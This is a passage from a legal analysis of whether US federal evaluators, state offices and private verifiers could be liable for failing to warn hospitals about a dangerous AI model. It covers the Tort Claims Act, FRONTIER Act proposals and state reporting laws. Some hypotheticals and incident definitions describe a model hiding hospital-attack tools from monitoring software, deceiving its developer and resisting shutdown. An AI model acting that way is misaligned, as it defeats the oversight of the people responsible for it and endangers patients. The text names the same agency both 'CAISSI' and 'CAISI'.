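When section 324A is applied to an AI evaluator, the other person is the developer and the third person is a patient. The developer's reliance can therefore be enough, which makes the section more generous to claimants than the English rule on assumption of responsibility. If CAISSI carelessly missed the flaw, and the developer had cut back its own testing because CAISSI was doing the work, the patients' families might have a claim even though no patient had heard of CAISSI.

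CAISI is in a better position if it found the flaw and told the developer but not the hospitals. The developer then knew about the flaw and was not relying on CAISI to find it, and CAISI's silence left the hospitals no worse off than if nobody had tested the model. The families would have to argue that CAISI had taken over the developer's own duty to protect patients, which would be difficult if the developer kept its own safety team and made the final decision on release.

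Section 324A covers only physical harm to people or property. Much of the hospitals' loss would be lost income and the cost of recovery, so they would have a weaker claim than the families, as they would in England.

### Harm abroad, false statements and dangerous activities

The Act excludes any claim that arises in a foreign country. In *Sosa v Alvarez-Machain* (2004), a Mexican doctor sued over his abduction in Mexico, which American officials had planned from California. The Supreme Court held that the exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if officials made the decisions behind it in the United States. If a federal evaluator in Maryland kept quiet about a model's dangers and criminals used the model to attack hospitals in Manchester, patients harmed there would have no claim under the Act.

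The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how much this matters. The malware disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for its own spying for more than five years before telling Microsoft. Criticism of the NSA, however strong, does not change the fact that the hospitals suffered their losses in England.

The Act also excludes claims arising from misrepresentation, which covers careless as well as deliberate false statements. In *United States v Neustadt* (1961), a couple overpaid for a house after a federal agency carelessly overvalued it. The Supreme Court rejected their claim because they had lost money by relying on what the government told them. But in *Block v Neal* (1983), it allowed a claim by a woman whose house had serious defects. A federal agency had undertaken to supervise the builder, and she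 complained of careless supervision rather than a false statement.

The institute that reassured the hospitals would rely on *Neustadt*, which is a problem for claimants because reassurance was their strongest argument in England. They could reply that they are suing over a careless test, like the careless supervision in *Block*, but the reply fails if the test was sound and only the announcement was wrong. The families could also argue that their claims are about deaths, whereas the court in *Neustadt* noted that misrepresentation, as a separate civil wrong, mostly concerns financial and business dealings.

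Finally, claimants have to prove fault. Many states make people pay for damage from unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, even if they took every reasonable precaution. In *Laird v Nelms* (1972), the Supreme Court refused to apply that rule to the government when sonic booms from military aircraft damaged a house in North Carolina. If a model escaped from a federal test and attacked a hospital, patients' families would still have to show that the staff running the test did something wrong, even if state law came to treat such tests as unusually dangerous.

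### The discretionary function exception

The exception most likely to defeat a claim over AI testing protects choices that the law leaves to officials' judgment, if that kind of judgment can involve public policy. Congress wanted to keep judges from second-guessing political, social and economic decisions in negligence cases. The exception applies even if the official chose badly.

*United States v Varig Airlines* (1984) shows how the discretionary function exception protects a body that approves products. In 1973 a fire in a lavatory on a Boeing 707 killed most of the people on board. The airline and the families blamed the federal aviation agency, which had certified this type of aircraft. They said the lavatory's waste bin did not meet fire-safety rules. There was no sign that any inspector had looked at the bin. The agency left most of the checking to manufacturers and examined only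 a sample of their work.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claims. It reasoned that an agency with limited staff had to decide how much to check and which manufacturers to trust, and that those were policy decisions. CAISI could make the same argument if it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons but not whether it could help attack hospital software.

Four years later, in *Berkovitz v United States* (1988), the court explained when the government can be liable for approving a product. Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from an oral vaccine in 1979, when he was two months old, and the disease left him almost completely paralysed. His family said that federal regulators had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the law required the manufacturer to submit, and had released a batch that did not meet safety standards.

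The court set a two-step test. A judge first asks whether a statute, regulation or policy told the employee exactly what to do. If it did, the exception does not apply, because the employee had no choice to make. If the employee had a choice, the judge then asks whether it was the kind that involves policy. The regulators had no power to license a vaccine without the data, so the exception would not protect them if they had done so. It also would not protect them if they had a fixed policy of checking every batch and let a failing one through. It might protect a judgment about whether the vaccine was safe enough, depending on whether the regulators were weighing policy or applying a scientific standard.

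Plaintiffs can win on this distinction. In *In re Sabin Oral Polio Vaccine* (1993), a federal appeals court upheld a finding of liability against the government because regulators had approved vaccine that did not meet a mandatory test standard.

*United States v Gaubert* (1991) made it harder to sue over day-to-day carelessness. Federal regulators had become closely involved in running a troubled savings bank in Texas, even advising on whom to hire. After the bank failed, its former chairman sued for $100 million. The Supreme Court held that the exception covers routine decisions as well as high-level planning. If the rules give an employee a choice, a judge presumes that the choice involves policy. The court said the exception does not cover careless driving on official business, because a driver's decisions have nothing to do with policy.

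Under *Gaubert*, a judge asks whether the decision *could* involve policy, not what the official actually considered. In Canada, the city's policy defence failed in *Nelson v Marchi* because nobody had weighed the options. An American evaluator that forgot to warn hospitals could therefore argue that decisions about warnings usually involve policy, so it does not matter that it forgot. Some appeals courts resist this argument. In *Coulthurst v United States* (2000), a prisoner was hurt when the cable on a weight machine snapped. The court held that the exception would not protect an inspector who had been too lazy to look at the machine properly.

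### Warnings as a matter of policy

American courts have often treated decisions about warning the public as policy choices. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the government tested nuclear weapons above ground in Nevada, and fallout drifted over towns in Utah and nearby states. Residents who developed cancer said officials had not warned them or told them how to reduce their exposure. A trial judge found the government liable in 10 of 24 representative cases, but in *Allen v United States* (1987) an appeals court reversed the decision because the law had left public safety measures to officials' judgment. Congress set up a compensation scheme three years later.

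*Allen* is a serious obstacle for the hospitals. The government's own bombs had produced the fallout, so it was much more responsible for the danger than CAISSI would be for somebody else's model.

The facts of *Brown v United States* (1986) are closer to the example. Fishermen drowned in a storm off Massachusetts that the National Weather Service had not predicted. The Service had not told the fishing fleet that one of its buoys had a faulty wind sensor. The trial judge compared the buoy to the lighthouse in *Indian Towing* and ruled for the families. The appeals court reversed, holding that the government could decide how reliable a forecasting service to provide and whether to warn users about its gaps.

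Other courts have treated safety more as a technical matter. In *Whisnant v United States* (2005), a man said that mould in a shop on a naval base had made him ill, and that the Navy had known about it for years. The federal appeals court for the western states let him sue, because removing a known health hazard called for professional judgment rather than a political choice. The families would cite *Whisnant* if CAISSI's staff had followed a standard procedure for scoring models and got the score wrong. The case would be much harder to apply to a decision to keep a correct result secret.

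### What *Martin* changed

The Supreme Court's most important recent decision on the Act is *Martin v United States* (2025). In 2017 FBI agents raided the wrong house in a suburb of Atlanta, set off a stun grenade and pointed guns at a couple. The seven-year-old son of one of them was also at home. The lower court dismissed the family's case, partly because it thought federal officials had a special constitutional defence whenever their actions had some connection with federal policy and complied with federal law.

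The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that defence, which would have been valuable to an evaluator because almost any AI test has some connection with federal policy. But the court also held that a provision allowing claims for assaults and similar wrongs by law-enforcement officers does not override the discretionary function exception. It sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the exception protected the agents. In a separate opinion, Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, saw good reason to think it did not.

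*Martin* therefore removes one defence and leaves the most important one in place. In *United States Postal Service v Konan* (2026), the court held that a different exception, for undelivered mail, covers letters that postal workers deliberately withheld. Neither decision suggests that the court wants to make it easier to sue over silence.

### Cases about information that the government did not use

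Despite these obstacles, the government has paid hundreds of millions of dollars over dangers it knew about. Most of the money went to victims of three mass shootings.

In April 2015 Dylann Roof tried to buy a pistol in South Carolina. The FBI examiner who checked his record saw a drug arrest that could have disqualified him. Her instructions required her to get the details from the police force that had arrested him, but she contacted only other forces. The law let the shop complete the sale after three business days without an answer, and in June Roof used the pistol to murder nine people at a church in Charleston.

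In *Sanders v United States* (2019), an appeals court allowed the survivors and families to sue because the examiner had failed to follow a mandatory instruction. It rejected a claim over the FBI's decision to deny examiners access to a database containing the police report, because the decision was a policy choice. The government settled for $88 million in 2021.

The Sutherland Springs case went to trial. An Air Force court had convicted Devin Kelley of assaulting his wife and stepson, which barred him from buying guns. Defence Department rules required the Air Force to send his fingerprints and conviction to the FBI, but it did not. Kelley passed the background checks, and in November 2017 he killed 26 people, counting an unborn child, at a church in Texas.

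In *Holcombe v United States* (2021), the judge held that the Air Force had undertaken to report such convictions and had done so carelessly. He found it 60 per cent responsible for the shooting, and Kelley 40 per cent. He said the government had known more than anyone else, even Kelley's family, about the violence Kelley was capable of. In 2022 he awarded the victims more than $230 million. The government appealed, then agreed in 2023 to settle for $144.5 million.

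In January 2018 a woman told the FBI's tip line that she feared Nikolas Cruz would get into a school and start shooting. The FBI did not pass the call to its Miami office, and about six weeks later Cruz killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. The FBI admitted that its staff had not followed established procedures. In 2022 the Justice Department agreed to pay $127.5 million to settle 40 claims over the shooting, without admitting fault. The settlement shows that the government took the claims seriously, but it is not a precedent.

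All three cases involved a named individual and a procedure for handling information about him, which an AI evaluator would rarely have. In the two gun-sale cases, the information would also have gone into a system designed to stop the sale, but there is no comparable system for warning every hospital about a dangerous model.

The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, is closer to AI testing because the danger affected a whole city and another body had created it. In 2014 Flint began taking its water from a river without treating it properly, and lead from old pipes got into the supply. An expert at the federal Environmental Protection Agency warned about the lead in June 2015, but the agency did not issue an emergency order until January 2016. Its inspector general later found that the agency had the authority and enough information to act seven months earlier.

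In *Burgess v United States* (2019), a federal judge refused to dismiss the residents' claims against the agency. She held that the discretionary function exception did not bar the claims and that Michigan's version of the section 324A rule could impose a duty of care. She did not decide whether the agency had been negligent. The decision helps people suing a regulator that delayed an emergency order, but it is a trial judge's preliminary ruling, and courts elsewhere do not have to follow it.

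### CAISSI and the NSA

CAISSI tests models under voluntary agreements, and no statute tells it which tests to run or whom to warn. Congress and the Commerce Department have left those choices to officials, who could argue they had to weigh public safety against the developer's cooperation and the risk of helping criminals. The exception would therefore probably protect the silent institute if it were part of CAISSI.

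The families' best chance would be to find an internal rule that somebody had broken. In *Sanders*, a line in the examiner's instructions was enough. If CAISSI's manual required staff to report every serious flaw in hospital software to the federal cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, and nobody did, the exception would not protect the omission. The families would still need a duty under state law, because breaking a federal rule does not by itself make anyone liable under the Act. An agency can avoid the problem by writing "should consider" instead of "must" in its manual, but its staff would then have less certain instructions.

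Neither CAISSI nor the NSA licenses models, so neither has a duty to refuse permission when data is missing, as the vaccine regulators had in *Berkovitz*. The NSA's director does decide whether a model meets the classified threshold under Executive Order 14409. If the threshold were a fixed score and an analyst miscopied the number, a judge might see a clerical mistake rather than a policy choice. But if the director had weighed the model's value to American intelligence against the danger to hospitals, the discretionary function exception would almost certainly apply.

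Secrecy makes both kinds of mistake hard to prove. *United States v Reynolds* (1953) arose from the crash of a military aircraft that was testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians killed in the crash sued under the Tort Claims Act and asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the government withhold it on national-security grounds, and the widows later settled for less than the trial judge had awarded. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment.

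The patients' families could face the same refusal if they asked for the NSA's test records, and without those records they could not show that anyone had missed a mandatory step.

If CAISSI damaged the hospitals through its own test, it could not argue that it had merely failed to warn them, but it might still argue that its choice of safeguards was a policy matter. A judge would be more likely to accept that argument for a decision about how much to spend on a secure laboratory than for an engineer's failure to disconnect a test machine from the internet.

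### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Congress could create more mandatory steps. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

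Under the bill, the Secretary can stop a model only if it poses a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The attack in the hospital example cost £40 million, so the Secretary could not have stopped the model unless officials had foreseen a much larger attack, or one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 patients.

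Even above that threshold, the bill says the Secretary "may" issue an order, so nobody could sue on the basis that the statute required one. The Secretary can act on a preliminary view by issuing a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on the latest facts.

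The word "shall" appears mostly in the steps that protect the developer. The Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger is too urgent. If the developer asks for a hearing within 10 days, the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30. The Secretary must also lift an order once the danger has passed and send Congress a copy of every order within three days. If officials skipped one of these steps, the developer would have a complaint, but it would not help the hospitals.

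The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who "shall review" every report developers submit about a serious incident or a catastrophic risk, and this mandatory duty could help the hospitals. Suppose a developer reported that its model could attack hospital software and nobody at the Commerce Department opened the report. Under *Berkovitz*, the discretionary function exception should not bar a suit over that failure. The exception probably would apply if an official read the report and decided against an emergency order.

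The hospitals would still have to find a duty in state law and show that reading the report would have made a difference. Even a diligent official might have decided to do nothing, and the bill does not require anyone to warn the people at risk. It requires the Under Secretary to restrict developers' reports to staff who need to know about them, which could discourage officials from alerting hospitals. The Secretary has to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, but not provisional ones, so a hospital might hear nothing from the government for the first 45 days of an emergency.

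Judicial review under the bill would also mainly benefit developers. Only the federal district court in Washington, DC, could review an emergency order, and in most cases only once the order was final. The court could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The bill provides no way to challenge a decision *not* to issue an order. Under *Heckler v Chaney* (1985), American courts presume that they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action, so hospitals that sued to make the Secretary act would probably lose.

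The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 relied on other powers. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties questioned the legal basis for those controls, and that the Commerce Department lifted them at the end of the month. Under the bill, hospitals could no longer argue that another agency should have stopped the model because of such a risk, and would have to blame the Commerce Department.

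No clause in the bill makes the government liable for a careless decision made under it or protects the government from such a claim, so the general rules of the Tort Claims Act would apply. Liability in general is unlikely to have been overlooked, because the bill gives private verifiers broad immunity.

### Rival proposals

Anthropic has offered members of Congress a draft that would give officials less power. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model. The draft's threshold for deaths, injuries and damage is about the same as the FRONTIER Act's, and the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but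 weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

A company that the federal government forced to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval. The requirement would also make it harder to sue the government. Officials would have discretion over whether to go to court, and the hospitals would have to prove that a judge would have granted the request. If officials asked and the judge refused, the Commerce Department could hardly be liable for the release.

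Senators have discussed a third approach. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of some of the most advanced models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have and had published no text by mid-September.

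The Senate draft would also impose a "duty of care" on developers. The Secretary of Commerce could ask them to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This power would give the government more information about dangerous models, but would not by itself create a duty to warn anyone about them.

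The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), proposed by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown only after an incident. Incidents include a model resisting shutdown, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage, but not events during structured testing. A government test that revealed the danger to hospitals would therefore not be enough for an order, and the Secretary could not be at fault for failing to issue one before the attack.

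| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Court review | Government liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | District court in Washington, normally after a final order | No clause |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Similar threshold, for three kinds of danger | A judge decides from the start | None reported |
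| Senate draft | The federal government; details undecided in September | When the government judges certain advanced models unsafe | Challenge in federal court | Unknown, without a published text |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a serious incident | Federal appeals court in Washington | No clause |

### After the November 2026 elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote by the full House in December. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

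Democrats won control of both chambers in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's timetable and its Commerce Committee in January, so the future of their draft is uncertain. Anthropic's proposal was still an early, private draft in November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

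The FRONTIER Act has better prospects, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties. A Democratic Congress would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to pass it into law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law in doubt.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version of the bill that would let states keep their own stronger laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her office had not released the full text by the end of the month. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. The new version would also require more incident reports, so the Commerce Department would learn about more dangers. None of the reported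 changes deals with what the government would owe the people at risk once it knew about a danger.

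## American state offices and licensed private verifiers

California, New York and Illinois have moved faster than Congress, passing incident-reporting laws that require officials to read developers' reports but not to warn anyone. California has also begun to regulate verifiers, which are private organisations that audit developers or assess their models under a government licence or registration.

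### What the offices must do with a report

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the Office of Emergency Services "shall review" developers' incident reports and "may transmit" them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the section on incidents. As in the FRONTIER Act, only "shall" creates a duty. An official therefore breaks the law by never opening a report, but probably not by reading it and declining to pass it on.

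Before passing on a report, the California office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Most of these risks are reasons to keep the report secret, and public safety can be one too, since a leaked report might help criminals.

The final text of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same two verbs. Officials may pass reports to other government bodies "at their discretion", and can weigh factors including the severity of the incident and any continuing risk. They must at least consider telling the state's Attorney General. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each report to go to two bodies, and both must review it. That law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although many of the developers' duties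 begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Developer's normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
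| What officials must do | Review developers' reports | Review developers' reports; consider telling the Attorney General | Review developers' reports |
| What officials may do | Pass reports to other parts of government | Pass reports to other parts of government | Pass reports to other parts of government |
| First anonymised summary due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. None of the laws specifies what that authority must then do. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and hospitals are not among the possible recipients. The public can also submit reports, but officials only "may" review them, so they could lawfully leave an outside researcher's warning unread.

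### Most test results are not incidents

The three laws define a critical safety incident in almost the same way. It covers these events:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a person is hurt or killed.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
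- A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

As in the FRONTIER Act, the threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also be acting without meaningful human oversight.

In the hospital example, the finding that the model can attack hospital software would therefore not be reportable as an incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. Even the attack itself might not count, since criminals directed it and the hospitals lost £40 million, far below the threshold. Large developers must also send each state regular summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, but these cover only internal use of their models, and the duty to review incident reports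 does not extend to the summaries.

To test the liability rules, suppose instead that a model used inside the developer's company wrote tools to attack hospitals and hid this from the monitoring software. The developer reports this to the state as a sign of increased catastrophic risk, partly fixes the problem and releases the model. Criminals then use it to attack five hospitals in that state.

### California

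In California, a public body has to pay damages only if a statute makes it liable. The families' best hope is section 815.6 of the Government Code, which makes a public body liable for an injury caused by its breach of a mandatory duty, if the duty was designed to protect against that kind of injury and the body cannot show reasonable diligence. Section 815.6 itself gives people the right to sue, as the state's Supreme Court explained in *Haggis v City of Los Angeles* (2000), so it does not matter that SB 53 gives them none.

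If nobody at the Office of Emergency Services opened the report, the families could point to the words "shall review". The state would reply that the legislature wanted to inform officials, not to protect individual patients. It could cite the statement of purpose in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), which refers to creating "more transparency" and says that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking care. The families could fairly answer that reports of deaths and loss of control are sent to an emergency office for more than record-keeping.

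Causation is a more serious problem. In *State Department of State Hospitals v Superior Court* (2015), the law required two experts to evaluate a possible sexually violent predator before his release from prison. The plaintiff alleged that the department had used only one. Four days after leaving prison, the man raped and murdered a woman. The California Supreme Court accepted that the department had a mandatory duty to use two experts, but it rejected the claim because a second expert, and then other officials, would have had to use their own judgment before anyone could detain him. The families would face the same problem. An official who read the report could still have chosen not to pass it on, and the agency that received it could have chosen not to warn hospitals.

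If an official read the report and decided to keep it confidential, the families would have to overcome the immunity in section 820.2. It protects public employees from liability for how they use discretion the law gives them, even if they use it badly. Their employer shares the protection. Californian judges have read this immunity more narrowly than federal judges read the discretionary function exception. In *Johnson v State of California* (1968), a state agency placed a 16-year-old with homicidal tendencies in a foster home without telling the foster mother, and he attacked her. The court held that the immunity covers basic policy decisions and did not excuse the failure to warn her.

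*Johnson* would help the families overcome the immunity but not establish that the office owed them a duty. In that case the agency had placed the boy in the woman's home, whereas the Office of Emergency Services has no dealings with hospitals. The families' case is closer to *Thompson v County of Alameda*, where the county had no duty to warn a whole neighbourhood about one teenager.

Claims in the other versions of the example would be little stronger. A public body in California is immune from liability when an employee gives false information. *Johnson* limited that immunity to financial and commercial losses, so after a false reassurance it would block most of the hospitals' claim but not necessarily the families'. No Californian office can block a frontier model. If the legislature created an office with that power, section 818.4 would protect it from liability for granting or refusing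 approval, and section 818.6 would protect it from liability for careless inspections of other people's property, though it is unclear whether testing software would count as such an inspection.

The licensing immunity in section 818.4 protects only discretionary decisions. In *Morris v County of Marin* (1977), the law required a county to obtain proof of workers' compensation insurance before giving a builder a permit. The county issued the permit without it, and an injured worker could therefore sue. A legislature that wanted an AI licensing body to be answerable could likewise write specific conditions that a developer must meet before approval.

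Families would also normally have only six months to present an injury claim to the state, and the incident report that might show they have a claim is confidential.

### New York

In New York, by contrast, a public body carrying out a governmental function is liable for negligence only if it owed the claimant a special duty, beyond its duty to the public. The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, applied this rule in *McLean v City of New York* (2009). A mother chose a home day-care provider from a list that the city gave her, and her baby suffered a brain injury there. The city should not have renewed the provider's registration, but the mother lost because the city owed her no special duty.

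A special duty can arise where officials breach a statute meant to benefit a particular class of people, where they promise to act and the claimant reasonably relies on the promise, or where they take control of a known and blatant danger. A claim based on the statute is very unlikely to succeed, because the RAISE Act creates no private right to sue over violations. The hospitals would have just as much trouble showing reliance, because they would not know that the office had received a report. The third route is also difficult, because the office does not control the model.

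A public reassurance would probably not support a claim either, because the claimant usually needs direct contact with officials. Even a personal promise may not be enough. In *Valdez v City of New York* (2011), a police officer told a woman that the police would arrest her threatening former partner immediately. She stayed at home, and he shot her the next day. The court held that she could not reasonably have relied on the promise without hearing that the police had arrested him. A hospital that received a personal assurance from the office would have a better claim if it had checked again before postponing its security work.

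Power to approve models would not necessarily make a state office liable to people those models harm. In 2005 the tour boat *Ethan Allen* capsized on Lake George, killing 20 people. State inspectors had certified the boat's passenger limit, which the families said was unsafe. In *Metz v State of New York* (2012), the court dismissed their claims because the inspection law protected the public generally. From January 2027, large developers will need a current disclosure statement on file to operate in New York. This requirement slightly resembles a licence, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, not whether a model is safe.

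New York's special duty rule applies even when officials cause the injury themselves. In *Ferreira v City of Binghamton* (2022), police shot an unarmed man during a no-knock raid on a home. The Court of Appeals required a special duty, but held that one arises when police plan and carry out a no-knock raid on a particular home. If a New York agency's own test damaged hospitals it had never identified, the hospitals might have no claim, whereas an English court would apply the ordinary negligence rules from *Robinson*.

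New York also gives officials immunity for discretionary decisions, provided they actually exercised discretion. An office that forgot about a report could not use that defence, but a claim against it would still fail if it owed the plaintiff no special duty.

### Illinois

Illinois's Tort Immunity Act gives local public bodies strong protection from liability for inspections, licensing and failures to prevent crime. It excludes the state itself, so it would not protect the emergency management agency or the Attorney General. It could protect a city police force that received a developer's 24-hour warning.

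People who sue Illinois do so in its Court of Claims, which can generally award each claimant no more than $2 million in an injury case. The court considers whether a private person would be liable. In *Coleman v East Joliet Fire Protection District* (2016), the Illinois Supreme Court abolished the rule that public bodies owe duties only to the public at large. The families would therefore avoid the main obstacle they would face in New York, but they would still have to explain why a private person who received the same report would have had to warn the hospitals.

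### California's two laws on verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Neither law gives private verifiers immunity or requires them to tell the state or the people at risk when they discover a dangerous model.

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one, according to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The verifiers must report to the agency and the legislature each year on their methods, funding and conflicts of interest. They do not have to report what they found in any model, so a complete annual report could omit a dangerous flaw that the verifier had discovered.

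Under AB 1405, from January 2029, only registered auditors may check the controls that a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. According to the final version in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must give the company a signed report that lists every deficiency it found, suitable remedies, and anything it could not examine. The auditor must also keep its evidence for 10 years, which would help claimants later. The legislature dropped an earlier clause that restricted auditors from disclosing confidential information, but a developer can still put such a clause in its contract with the auditor.

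The law also prohibits auditors from silencing or punishing staff who report an auditor's violations to the Attorney General. That clause does not protect an employee who thinks the audit was sound but the model is dangerous.

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer is complying with the rules on its safety framework, which may not involve testing a model. The developer can impose confidentiality and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. The act does not require auditors to report danger directly, and it does not give them immunity.

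Without immunity, ordinary negligence law applies. In *Bily v Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care over financial losses only to its client, but that if it intended other people to rely on its report, they may sue over careless statements in it. Claims over physical harm are easier to bring. In *Hanberry v Hearst Corporation* (1969), a California court allowed a woman who slipped in new shoes carrying the *Good Housekeeping* seal to sue the magazine's publisher for carelessly endorsing them. In *FNS Mortgage v Pacific General Group* (1994), another California court held that a private association that listed approved plumbing products could owe a duty of care to the owner of a building with defective pipes.

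Those cases concern approval, so they would help the families most if the verifier had publicly vouched for the model. A verifier that found the flaw, told the developer and gave no approval would have a good defence under section 324A of the *Restatement*, as would a federal evaluator that did the same.

SB 813 also makes an audit carried out to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that someone's development or use of AI caused harm. This helps a developer that paid for a careful audit, but it does not obviously help the verifier, which would be defending its audit rather than its development or use of a model.

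### Federal verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would create a national system of licensed verifiers for the largest developers. The verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, so a claimant would struggle to prove that a favourable verdict was careless.

The bill would instead discipline verifiers through their licences. Under the U.S. House version, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence after finding that models it had verified did not reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate repairs, and that the models fell short because the developer did not make them. This would give verifiers a strong incentive to document problems in writing.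 If the Under Secretary made the finding but did not revoke the licence, the discretionary function exception should not protect the government, since the bill would leave the Under Secretary no choice.

The same bill gives verifiers broad immunity. Revoking a verifier's licence might prevent further failures, but it would not compensate patients who had already been injured.

Anthropic's draft federal bill includes a 72-hour reporting duty. A fixed deadline makes a breach easy to prove, because a judge only has to compare two dates. The duty would protect hospitals only if the government passed the warning on to them.

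### The breast-implant certifier

The best guide to what a verifier must do with evidence of danger comes from European product law. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of approved medical silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a private German certifier, had assessed PIP's quality system under an EU directive on medical devices. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never checked the company's business records or tested an implant.

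Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued the certifier in Germany for €40,000. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not meet the directive's requirements had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court added that the certification system existed to protect patients, but that national law governed when they could claim damages.

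Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because the certifier had no evidence that should have prompted it to look further.

French courts reached a different result. A court of appeal had cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned that decision in October 2018 and sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal. The claimants argued that PIP's purchasing records would have shown that it bought far too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. In May 2021 the Paris court found that the certifier had been negligent. The German and French outcomes show that liability can depend heavily on whether a court expects a certifier to find warning signs in records it did not examine. EU lawmakers have since made surprise inspections of manufacturers compulsory.

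An AI verifier might similarly be hired to check only a developer's written safety procedures. If its staff found logs of the model attacking hospital software, then under the reasoning in *Schmitt* they could not ignore them, even if testing models was outside their usual work. They might have to ask for more tests, or withdraw their approval if the developer refused. But the ruling does not require a certifier to warn patients directly.

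American courts do not have to follow *Schmitt*, and its reasoning depends on a directive designed to protect patients. SB 813 and AB 1405 contain no comparable duty to follow up evidence of danger. The Californian law does require auditors to describe the gaps in their evidence, so an auditor that knew of the logs and left them out would have trouble defending its report.

### Verifiers and public offices compared

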